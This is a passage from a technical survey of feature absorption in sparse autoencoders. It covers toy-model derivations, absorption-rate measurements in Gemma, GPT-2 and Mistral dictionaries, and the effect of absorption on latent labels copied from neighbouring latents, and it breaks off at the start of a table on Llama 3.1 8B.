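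Rare latents are harder still, because their co-activation counts contain little information. If two latents each fire 200 times in 10 million tokens, the expected number of chance co-activations is 0.004. The observed count would therefore be zero whether the latents are siblings that exclude each other or are unrelated, and an Ising model cannot distinguish the two cases.

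## How feature absorption silences a general latent on some of its own cases

When a topic splits, the dictionary can keep a general latent alongside the narrower ones. For example, it can have a latent for "starts with S" and others for particular words that start with S. The general latent may then stop firing on those particular words because their own latents have taken over its direction. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the "starts with S" latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short".

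Absorption is hard to notice because the general latent otherwise looks right. Its strongest examples all start with S, and its decoder column still points in the "starts with S" direction. The failure shows up only when someone tests a word that starts with S but doesn't activate the latent.

### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose a parent feature and its child have orthogonal unit directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The child never appears without the parent, so the only inputs on the topic are $\mathbf{p}$ alone and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. In the example, $\mathbf{p}$ stands for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ for whatever else the model represents about the word "short". As before, decoder columns have length one, and the figures leave out the small amount by which the penalty shrinks activations.

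A clean dictionary has one latent per feature. The parent latent's encoder and decoder vectors are both $\mathbf{p}$, and the child latent's are both $\mathbf{c}$. On the input $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, each latent has an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.

Now change the child's decoder column to $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. With an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, that latent reconstructs the whole input by itself. The parent's latent then has to stay silent, or the reconstruction would contain $\mathbf{p}$ twice. An encoder vector of $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$ achieves this:

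$$(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{p} = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}) = 1-1 = 0 .$$

The child's encoder still only has to detect $\mathbf{c}$. If it is $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c}$, it gives 0 on $\mathbf{p}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$.

| Input | Clean: parent's latent | Clean: child's latent | Clean: sum | Absorbing: parent's latent | Absorbing: child's latent | Absorbing: sum |
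|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is $0.59\lambda$ lower for the absorbing dictionary whenever the child appears. The loss has no term for whether a latent fires on all the inputs a person would expect it to.

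*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a blog post, describes the more general concern that the L1 penalty can produce latents for common combinations of features instead of for the features themselves. In absorption, a latent for the combination replaces the latent for only one of the two features. The parent feature still has its own latent because it sometimes appears alone. If it never did, that latent would have nothing left to reconstruct, and the result would be the complete split described in the previous section.

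Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without adding reconstruction error only if the child never appears without its parent. Reconstructing $\mathbf{c}$ alone from the absorbing dictionary would require activations of $\sqrt{2}$ on the child's latent and $-1$ on the parent's, but ReLU rules out negative activations. The best option is an activation of 0.71 on the child's latent, which gives $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/2$ and a squared error of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the absorbing dictionary would have a lower total loss than the clean one only if the child appeared with its parent more than about 85 times for every time it appeared alone.

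### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues tested this in a toy model whose true features they knew. They gave four features random directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always with a strength of 1. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million such inputs, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003.

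When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Each latent's decoder column matched one feature, and its encoder separated that feature from the rest.

In the other condition, feature 1 could occur only when feature 0 did. It still appeared in 5% of inputs, so one in five of the parent's appearances now included the child. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed the same, but the other two showed absorption:

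| Latent | Encoder detects | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | feature 0 without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Child's | feature 1 | feature 0 + feature 1 |

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post by the same group, gives the activations for this set-up. The parent's latent activated at 0.99 when only the parent was present. When both were present, the parent's latent was at 0 and the child's was at 1.42, almost exactly $\sqrt{2}$. The very low L1 coefficient also fits the derivation. If the child never appears alone, absorption adds no error, so any positive penalty favours absorption.

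Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They define a family of dictionaries with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In the notation used above, the parent's encoder is $\mathbf{p}-\delta\mathbf{c}$ and its decoder is $\mathbf{p}$, while the child's encoder is $\mathbf{c}$ and its decoder is $\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p}$. The proof goes as follows:

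1. On $\mathbf{p}$ alone, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact.
2. On $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, so it is exact for every $\delta$.
3. If both features are present with probability $q$ and the parent alone with probability $r$, the expected sum of activations is $q(2-\delta)+r$.
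4. This falls at a rate of $q$ as $\delta$ rises, so if the child ever appears, the loss is lowest at $\delta=1$.

The length of the child's decoder column grows from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ in this family, so part of the reduction in the sum of activations comes from the loophole that Bricken and colleagues closed by fixing the length of every column. Absorption still reduces the sum if the child's column is fixed at length one. The child's latent then needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so full absorption reduces the sum by 0.59 instead of 1.

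The proof compares dictionaries within one family. It doesn't show that training will produce a dictionary from that family, though the toy experiment is evidence that it can. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption to partial minima, which are points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Its example is a dictionary with one latent for Border Collies and another for the three remaining breeds of dog. According to the paper, such minima explain why absorption persists even with careful training.

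*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that a feature must satisfy to be stable under training. Roughly, turning one feature off should not change the range of values the others can take. A parent and child fail this condition, because when "starts with S" is off, "short" must be off too.

### When absorption is only partial

In both the derivation and the main toy experiment, the child always occurs with its parent, and both features have a fixed strength. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

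In one variant, the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. At the lower of two penalties, the parent's latent still fired when both features were present, but its activation was 0.61 instead of 1. The child's latent activated at 1.07 when both features were present and at 0.93 when the child was alone. The length-one version of the family above predicts these three values when $\delta = 0.39$.

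The same algebra explains why some absorption occurs here. A small $\delta$ reduces the penalty by roughly $\delta\lambda$ on each joint input, but adds a squared error of only about $\delta^2$ on each input where the child appears without the parent. A small enough $\delta$ therefore lowers the loss for any positive penalty, however often the child appears alone. This suggests that partial absorption should be common among correlated features, even without a strict hierarchy.

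With a penalty four times as high, absorption was complete. The parent's latent was silent when both features were present, and the child's latent had an activation of 1.40 with both and 0.70 with the child alone. When the child is alone, the reconstruction includes about half a unit of the absent parent. The post also reports, without explaining why, that the child's encoder had picked up part of the parent's direction. The activations suggest that the encoder needs a positive component along $\mathbf{p}$ so that the parent's presence raises the latent's activation from 0.70 to 1.40, and a negative bias so that the parent doesn't activate the latent by itself.

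In another variant, the child never appeared alone, but the parent's strength varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single decoder column has a fixed ratio of $\mathbf{p}$ to $\mathbf{c}$, so the parent's latent has to supply the rest of $\mathbf{p}$. When both features had a strength of 1, the parent's latent fired weakly, at 0.20. With the parent at 0.90, its activation fell to 0.10, and with the parent at 0.75, it didn't fire.

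Whether this counts as co-activation depends heavily on the threshold. If we extrapolate from those figures, the parent's latent stops activating when the parent's strength drops below about 0.80. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the latent is above zero on about 98% of the child's inputs, which looks like a clean dictionary, but above 0.5 on fewer than 1% of them, which looks like complete absorption. A threshold of 0.5 would hardly affect the parent's other inputs, where the latent's activation was around 1.1.

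### Absorption without an L1 penalty

The derivation doesn't apply directly to TopK dictionaries, but absorption also frees one of their $k$ places for active latents. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK autoencoder on 12 features with $k=2$, which allows an average of two active latents per input. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of the parent's inputs, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. The autoencoder again learned a clear absorption pattern.

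An average input contains $0.40+0.24+10\times0.15=2.14$ features, so a clean dictionary would need slightly more active latents than the limit allows. Absorption helped because it lowers the average number of active latents to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore tests a case where the limit is slightly too tight for the clean solution, and it provides less evidence about dictionaries with a looser limit.

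Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also study absorption with a penalty on the number of active latents, but they use the word for a different outcome. In their model, each child has the direction $\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the shared parent direction and $\alpha\mathbf{r}_i$ is what sets that child apart. If $k$ children are active at once, a dictionary of children reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only a parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

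$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the children's latents disappear and one general latent remains. The remaining latent fires on all of its topic's inputs, so the consequences for a neighbour label are the opposite of those in the toy experiment. They distinguish this from absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, which they attribute to the dynamics of L1 training. The batch TopK result is evidence against that attribution.

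### How absorption changes a neighbourhood

None of these toy experiments included a neighbour search. The figures below are calculated from the directions and firing rates in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, not measured. They assume full absorption. The row on siblings also assumes a second child feature that is as strong as the first, never appears with it, and has its own absorbing latent.

| Measure | Clean dictionary | After absorption |
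|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, parent and child | 0 | 0.71 |
| Encoder cosine, parent and child | 0 | −0.71 |
| Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires | 1 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information, parent and child | 2 bits | minus infinity |
| Decoder cosine, two siblings | 0 | 0.50 |

In the clean dictionary, the parent fires every time the child does, but their decoder columns have a low cosine similarity. After absorption, the cosine is high, but the two latents never fire together. A rule that required both a high cosine and frequent co-activation would miss the parent in both cases.

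*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some confirmation from a different toy model, in which the features form a tree of parents and children. In a standard dictionary, parent and child latents had similar decoder vectors, and a parent's latent did not fire when its children's latents did.

We can see that the two latents don't fire together only by counting per token, because they would usually appear to co-occur over 256-token blocks like those Li and colleagues use.

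In 1,000 inputs at the toy model's firing rates, the parent feature is present in 250 and the child in 50. After absorption, the parent's latent fires on 200 of those 250 inputs and the absorbing latent fires on the other 50.

| Label, and the latent that carries it | Clean: precision | Clean: coverage | Absorption: precision | Absorption: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's label on the parent's latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
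| Parent's label on the child's latent | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Child's label on the parent's latent | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most for a narrow, undescribed latent, and absorption doesn't change it. The parent's label describes 250 inputs, and the latent fires on 50 of them in either dictionary. Absorption does change the chance that a decoder search will suggest that label. At a cosine of 0, the parent would not normally be among the child's neighbours, but absorption raises the cosine to 0.71, which may make the parent the closest neighbour, ahead of any siblings at 0.50.

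Absorption does more damage when the undescribed latent is the parent's. Its nearest neighbours are then the absorbing latents, and a label copied from one of them would be wrong every time the parent's latent fired. In the clean dictionary, the label "the word *short*" would be true of a fifth of the inputs that activate the general latent, but after absorption it would be true of none, because "short" is one of the few words beginning with S that no longer activate that latent.

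A phrase that summed up several absorbing neighbours would do better, but even a correct label for the topic loses precision as the number of absorbing latents grows. If three absorbing latents each accounted for a fifth of the parent's inputs, the label "starts with S" would have a precision of only 0.40 on the parent latent.

### Children with more content of their own

The cosine of 0.71 depends on the parent and child having equal strength. Suppose that the child contributes $m$ units along $\mathbf{c}$, so the joint input is $\mathbf{p}+m\mathbf{c}$. The absorbing latent's decoder column is then $(\mathbf{p}+m\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{1+m^2}$, and its cosine with the parent's column is

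$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m^2}} .$$

Two siblings of the same size have a cosine of $1/(1+m^2)$. The sum of activations on a joint input falls from $1+m$ to $\sqrt{1+m^2}$.

| $m$ | Cosine, parent and child | Cosine, two siblings | Penalty saved per joint input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | $0.38\lambda$ |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | $0.59\lambda$ |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | $0.76\lambda$ |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | $0.90\lambda$ |
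| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | $0.95\lambda$ |

The saving from absorbing the parent gets larger as the cosine gets smaller, so it is largest for the children with the most content of their own. These children are also the least likely to appear next to the parent in a decoder search. The label precisions in the previous table don't depend on $m$, so the parent's latent can have the same gaps whether or not they can be found from its decoder neighbours.

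Real absorbing latents seem to fall towards the bottom of this table. In the cases Chanin and colleagues detected in language models, the absorbing latent usually had a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.15 with a linear probe for the parent feature. If the probe's direction were exactly $\mathbf{p}$, $m$ would be between about 7 and 20. With $m$ that large, a latent for "short" would probably have neighbours with related meanings, and the "starts with S" latent could easily be too far away to supply a label. Absorption would then affect neighbour labels mainly by leaving gaps in what the general latent detects, and much less by making parent and child latents neighbours.

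A large $m$ also makes absorption harder to see in the weights, because the parent's encoder only needs to be $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}/m$ for the parent to stay inactive on the joint input. The cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder rises from 0.71 in the original case, where $m=1$, to 0.99 when $m=8$. Zhang and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.94 for the main latents of 50 word families in Pythia-160m, a small language model, which is therefore compatible with absorption.

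Because of superposition, real features can't all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested whether absorption still occurs in this case, using ten features in nine dimensions, where unrelated features had cosines of about ±0.10. It did, with a higher L1 coefficient of 0.03. But in such a crowded space, an absorbing latent with $m=10$ would be no closer to its parent than an unrelated latent might be by chance.

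Some children of the same parent can appear together, as when a passage is about both algebra and geometry. If the algebra and geometry latents had both absorbed a parent for mathematics, each would add its own copy of $\mathbf{p}$. With $m=1$, the best reconstruction of $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{c}_2$ from the two absorbing latents has a squared error of $1/3$, while three clean latents reconstruct it exactly. We should therefore expect absorption to be more complete for words, since only one can occur at a given token, than for topics that overlap.

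The toy experiments on L1 dictionaries also had as many latents as features, a match nobody can arrange for a language model. A change to training had prevented absorption in the earlier toy models but appeared to fail on Gemma 2 2B. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, then looked at dictionaries with fewer or more latents than features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a related problem in which dictionaries that are too narrow mix correlated features in one latent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger synthetic benchmark that combines hierarchy, correlation and superposition, found signs of the same mixing. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered the latents' F1 scores as detectors of the true features, even as the dictionaries explained more of the variance. Such mixing could raise the cosine between two decoder columns without silencing either latent, so a high cosine alone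 doesn't prove absorption.

Most words also have more than one parent. "Short" starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. If the latent for "short" absorbed $n$ parents of strength 1, its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{n+m^2}$. With three parents and $m=1$, each cosine would be 0.50, so decoder cosine could not be used to choose between the parents' labels.

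## Absorption measured in language models

The toy models show how absorption can arise, but not how often it happens in a dictionary trained on a real language model. That is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a language model's features. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying spelling. Anyone can check whether a word starts with S, and every word that does is a child of the "starts with S" feature, so the task provides a known parent with many known children.

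### The first-letter task

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The test words were single tokens made only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt contained worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and stopped before the answer for a new word, such as "dog". The model did well at this for tokens of any length, so it can clearly identify most first letters.

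Chanin and colleagues recorded the activations at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing. The probes served as ground truth in two ways. Each probe's direction stood for the feature itself, and each word a probe classified correctly showed that the model represented the letter for that word. If a latent misses such a word, the reason can't be that the information was absent.

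For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, and choosing them with a one-latent sparse probe gave nearly identical results. But no dictionary had latents that classified words as well as the probes did. Latents in the sparser dictionaries missed more words, while those in the denser ones fired on more words that they shouldn't have. In layers 0 to 12, the average F1 was highest with roughly 25 to 50 active latents per token, and in later layers with 50 to 100. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, so no single setting was best for every letter.

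### The latent that misses "short"

The clearest case comes from a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active per token. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81. If it never fired on words that don't start with S, that score would mean it fired on only 68% of the words that do. The same score puts the precision of the label "starts with S" on this latent between 0.68 and 1.

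Chanin and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a series of words beginning with S. Latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. The probe still detected the S in "short", and the model could still spell the word.

To find out which latent the model was relying on, they used ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and seeing what changes. They measured the model's confidence in the right answer by

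$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g[l],$$

where $g[l]$ is the model's raw score (its logit) for the letter $l$ as the next token, and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the dictionary's reconstruction error back into the activations, so that inserting the dictionary didn't change the output by itself. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" changed $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

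Chanin and colleagues tested whether the ablation effect came from the "starts with S" direction, since latent 1085 presumably represents other things about the word too. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe to identify the first letter as S, even though the cosine between the two is only 0.12. That part makes up about 1.4% of the squared length of the decoder column.

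Latent 1085's small component along the probe can matter because the latent fires so strongly. A latent's contribution along the probe is its activation times its cosine with the probe. Latent 6510's cosine is roughly 0.6, about five times that of latent 1085, but latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on its own words, so the two contributions are about equal. The toy geometry predicts this pattern for a child with a lot of content of its own.

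### How the absorption rate works

One word proves that absorption exists but not that it is common. Chanin and colleagues therefore defined an absorption rate, which they compute for each letter as follows:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents. There can be several if the feature has split, as with upper-case and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
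3. On each of these words, estimate every latent's ablation effect with integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating the latents one by one.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent whose removal hurts the correct answer most has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

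Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by manual inspection, and they judge that any cosine cut-off between 0 and 0.05 would work about equally well, as would any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine cut-off is only a quick filter, and identifying absorption depends mainly on the ablation test. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions at each layer, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and roughly one unrelated latent in nine would pass the cut-off.

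The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Both trends make sense if absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. A sparser dictionary benefits more from silencing a general latent, and a wider one has room for more latents devoted to single words, which can absorb the letter. The rate showed no obvious trend across layers but varied widely from letter to letter.

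Chanin and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on the early layers of two other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and TopK for Llama as well, and found absorption with each method. The L1 dictionaries explained 74–89% of the variance in the activations, so broken training runs are unlikely to explain the result.

### What the rate misses

The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In the prompt about "dog", the model first computes the spelling at the token "dog" and then copies it to the end of the prompt, where it gives the answer. Chanin and colleagues patched activations from one run into another and found that this transfer happens around layer 18. Beyond that point, ablating a latent at "dog" can't affect the answer because the information has already moved, so the measured rate would fall to zero even if the amount of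 absorption hadn't changed.

In the layers where the metric works, it probably undercounts absorption. It requires that the main latents not fire at all, so it misses partial absorption, where they still fire weakly. It also requires one absorbing latent to dominate, so it misses words where several latents absorb the feature together. Later manual inspection for the SAEBench benchmark suggests that these omissions are serious, because in some dictionaries most cases of absorption involved one or both patterns.

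The choice of test words may lower the figure further. The rate weights every word in the sample equally, but "short" is far more common in ordinary text than most words beginning with S. If common words are more likely to have their own latents, as one would expect, absorption affects a larger share of running text than of the vocabulary. Chanin and colleagues didn't measure this.

But a silent latent doesn't always mean absorption. In a TopK dictionary, a latent can detect its feature and still be switched off because $k$ others scored higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The ablation test guards against mistaking it for absorption by requiring evidence that another latent supplies the missing letter. Counting the S words that latent 6510 misses would not, on its own, distinguish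 the two.

### The SAEBench version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the ablation step so that they could measure absorption at every layer. They look at how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be that direction at length one, $\mathbf{a}$ the model's activation vector, and $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ the contribution of latent $i$. Absorption is possible on a word if the main latents supply less of $\mathbf{p}$ than the model's activation contains:

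$$\sum_{i\in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} \;<\; \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{p} .$$

The word's score is then the share of the dictionary's $\mathbf{p}$ that comes from the absorbing latents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\in \text{abs}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i\in \text{abs}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_{i\in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}} .$$

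Words that fail the condition score 0, and the final score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. If the main latent supplies 0.2 units of "starts with S" and a latent for the word itself supplies 0.4, the word scores 0.67. The original metric would not count that word because the main latent is still active. *Feature Hedging* explains that SAEBench reports partial absorption separately as an "absorption fraction".

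The new metric can instead overstate absorption. Karvonen and colleagues' method can require a minimum cosine with the probe and a minimum contribution, and can cap the number of absorbing latents, but the settings they list disable all three limits. Any other latent with a positive contribution along $\mathbf{p}$ then counts as absorbing, even if it overlaps with the probe by accident.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose the main latent has an activation of 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the probe, and 100 unrelated latents are also active at 1, with random directions in 2,304 dimensions. About half of the unrelated latents have a positive cosine, averaging 0.017, so together they contribute 0.83, compared with 0.6 from the main latent. The negative ones would roughly cancel this out, but the score excludes them. Whenever the word meets the condition above, which would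 be about half the time, its score is 0.58 without any absorption. Real latents are neither random nor equally active, so this isn't an estimate of the actual error. But it does mean that figures like the 0.210 and 0.205 in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) are hard to interpret without knowing the settings behind them.

Comparisons between dictionaries are probably more reliable than the absolute scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using seven designs. Absorption increased with dictionary size for all seven designs, though only slightly for one. It decreased as more latents were active per token. Accidental overlap should increase with the number of active latents, so it can't easily explain this decrease.

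They also scored Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Wider dictionaries again scored worse in both models. These results support Chanin and colleagues' finding and extend it to later layers, a bigger model and a different way of detecting absorption. The evidence isn't entirely independent, since both metrics rely on the same spelling task and the same way of choosing the main latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) excluded the absorption metric from its audit of SAEBench, on the grounds that the metric diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

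### Rates in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi give actual percentages, for dictionaries trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and a published one for layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They report a mean score for partial absorption and a rate for full absorption, with stricter settings than those listed for SAEBench. The rules differ enough that figures from different papers shouldn't be compared directly:

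| | Chanin and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Dalili and Mahdavi, mean | Dalili and Mahdavi, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | All silent | May fire weakly | May fire weakly | All silent |
| Absorbing latents counted | One | Any number | Up to three | One |
| Minimum cosine with probe | 0.025 | None | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Evidence that they carry the letter | Ablation effect | Any positive contribution | At least 40% of the model's projection | At least 40% of the model's projection |

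The rates of full absorption for first letters in GPT-2, averaged over three training runs, were as follows:

| Design and number of latents | 60 active per token | 120 active | 240 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| TopK, 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| TopK, 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| BatchTopK, 12,288 | 20.7% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| BatchTopK, 24,576 | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
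| BatchTopK, 49,152 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 33.6% |

On roughly a tenth to a third of the words whose first letter the probe can identify, none of the letter's main latents fires and another latent seems to represent the letter instead. At a rate of 20%, this limits the precision of a label like "starts with S" to at most 0.80 on these words, even if we count all the main latents together.

The trends are much less consistent than in Gemma. TopK dictionaries mostly have less full absorption when more latents are active, as Chanin and colleagues found, but BatchTopK dictionaries mostly have more. Width has no consistent effect either, since full absorption rises steadily with width for TopK with 60 active latents but falls steadily for BatchTopK with 120. The model's small size may be part of the reason. On metrics of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in Pythia-160m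 than in Gemma 2 2B, and they suspect that small models represent things like spelling less robustly. The claim that wider and sparser dictionaries have more absorption therefore has fairly good support in the Gemma models, but it can't be treated as a general rule.

In the largest TopK dictionary with 60 active latents, 25.5% of words were fully absorbed, but the mean score was only 12.0%. A fully absorbed word should score 1 on the mean measure, so the mean can be lower only because it excludes latents whose cosine with the probe is below 0.1. More than half of the fully absorbed words must therefore have had their letter supplied by a latent below that cutoff. Even a cosine above 0.1 can arise by chance, since GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and well over a hundred random directions in a dictionary of this size would exceed that value. Some of the latents below the cutoff may have absorbed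 the letter as a very small component, and others may overlap with the probe by accident. The metric can't distinguish these cases without ablation.

In the 65,536-latent Mistral dictionary, full absorption was 17.0% but the mean score was 66.1%. Even if every fully absorbed word scored 100%, the remaining words would have to average 59%. So on a typical word the main latents fire, but other latents supply more of the letter than they do. Accidental overlap is unlikely to explain this, because a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions. A test that counted the main latents as firing whenever their activation was above zero would miss most of this absorption.

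Spelling is an unusual feature and may not tell us much about topics, so Dalili and Mahdavi ran a similar test on ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used words as they occur in ordinary text instead of spelling prompts. In the GPT-2 dictionaries with 24,576 latents and 120 active per token, full absorption was 25.0% for TopK and 29.6% for BatchTopK, and the mean scores were 52.7% and 55.2%. The TopK rate had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across three runs, so retraining the same kind of dictionary can change it substantially.

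These rates may include some ordinary splitting. If a dictionary has a latent for each country but none for countries in general, the sparse probe will pick the latents for common countries as the main ones. Latents for rare countries add too little to F1 to be included, so the metric can record them as absorbing a general latent that never existed. Someone relying on the label "countries" has much the same problem in either case, because the latents that carry it miss some countries.

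### Labels that leave out an absorbed role

None of these studies tested neighbour labels, so their implications for such labels have to be inferred. The measured cosines suggest that latent 1085 is unlikely to inherit the label "starts with S" from latent 6510, which would be far too broad for it.

The figure of 0.12 is the cosine between latent 1085 and the probe. Chanin and colleagues don't report the cosine between latents 1085 and 6510, but if the probe's direction is all they have in common, it would be about $0.6\times0.12=0.07$. That is 3.5 standard deviations above zero, but in a dictionary of 16,000 latents with random directions, four or five unrelated ones would be at least as close to latent 1085 by chance. Latents for related words, such as "brief" or "long", would probably be much closer. A search for the ten nearest neighbours could therefore easily miss latent 6510.

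Co-activation wouldn't find it either, because latent 6510 doesn't fire on the word that activates latent 1085. The linear probe does better, since 0.12 is almost six standard deviations above zero and hardly any random direction would reach it. However, training the probe requires knowing in advance to look for first letters.

Latent 1085 would therefore probably get a label about length or brevity. That label might be too broad in the usual way, but it would also omit that the latent carries the information that "short" starts with "s". Label precision and label coverage can't reveal the omission, because both measure when a latent fires, not what it adds to the reconstruction. The label "the word *short*" could score close to 1 on both while omitting the spelling information.

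A label written from the latent's own activating examples would have the same gap as a neighbour label, because forty passages containing "short" don't indicate that the latent has taken over representing an S. With cosines this small, the decoder's geometry usually won't reveal that role either.

The omission matters most when someone uses labels to decide which latents to change. Suppose a researcher tries to remove first-letter information from Gemma 2 2B by switching off every latent with a label about first letters. They would switch off latent 6510, but this would not affect "short", and latent 1085 would stay on.

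Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual strength, to see whether the model would give the new letter instead. With the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, the average effect was substantial, but the edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption is a plausible reason for the failures, though the experiment doesn't rule out others.

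## Recorded cases where a neighbourhood label misstates when a latent fires

Very few studies have given latents their neighbours' labels and measured how well those labels fit. More often, researchers group similar latents and describe what each one does. Those descriptions can show where a shared label would have been wrong.

### A direct test on Llama 3.1 8B

The clearest direct test is a baseline in a paper with a different aim. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe latents. To check that these models did more than repeat the descriptions of similar latents, they compared them with a rule that simply copies the nearest one:

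$$\text{label}(\mathbf{v}) = \text{label of}\; \arg\max_{\mathbf{v}_i \in S}\; \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v} .$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of the undescribed latent and $S$ is the set of labelled latents. The latents came from Llama Scope, a public collection of dictionaries with 131,000 latents for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of latents. Li, Guo and colleagues held out 50 latents per layer, 1,550 in total, and scored the labels produced for them in two ways. A language model judged how close each label was in meaning to the latent's Neuronpedia label. Another model, the simulator, used the label to predict the latent's activation at each token of a passage, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

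| Source of the label | Similarity to the latent's own label | Correlation with activations |
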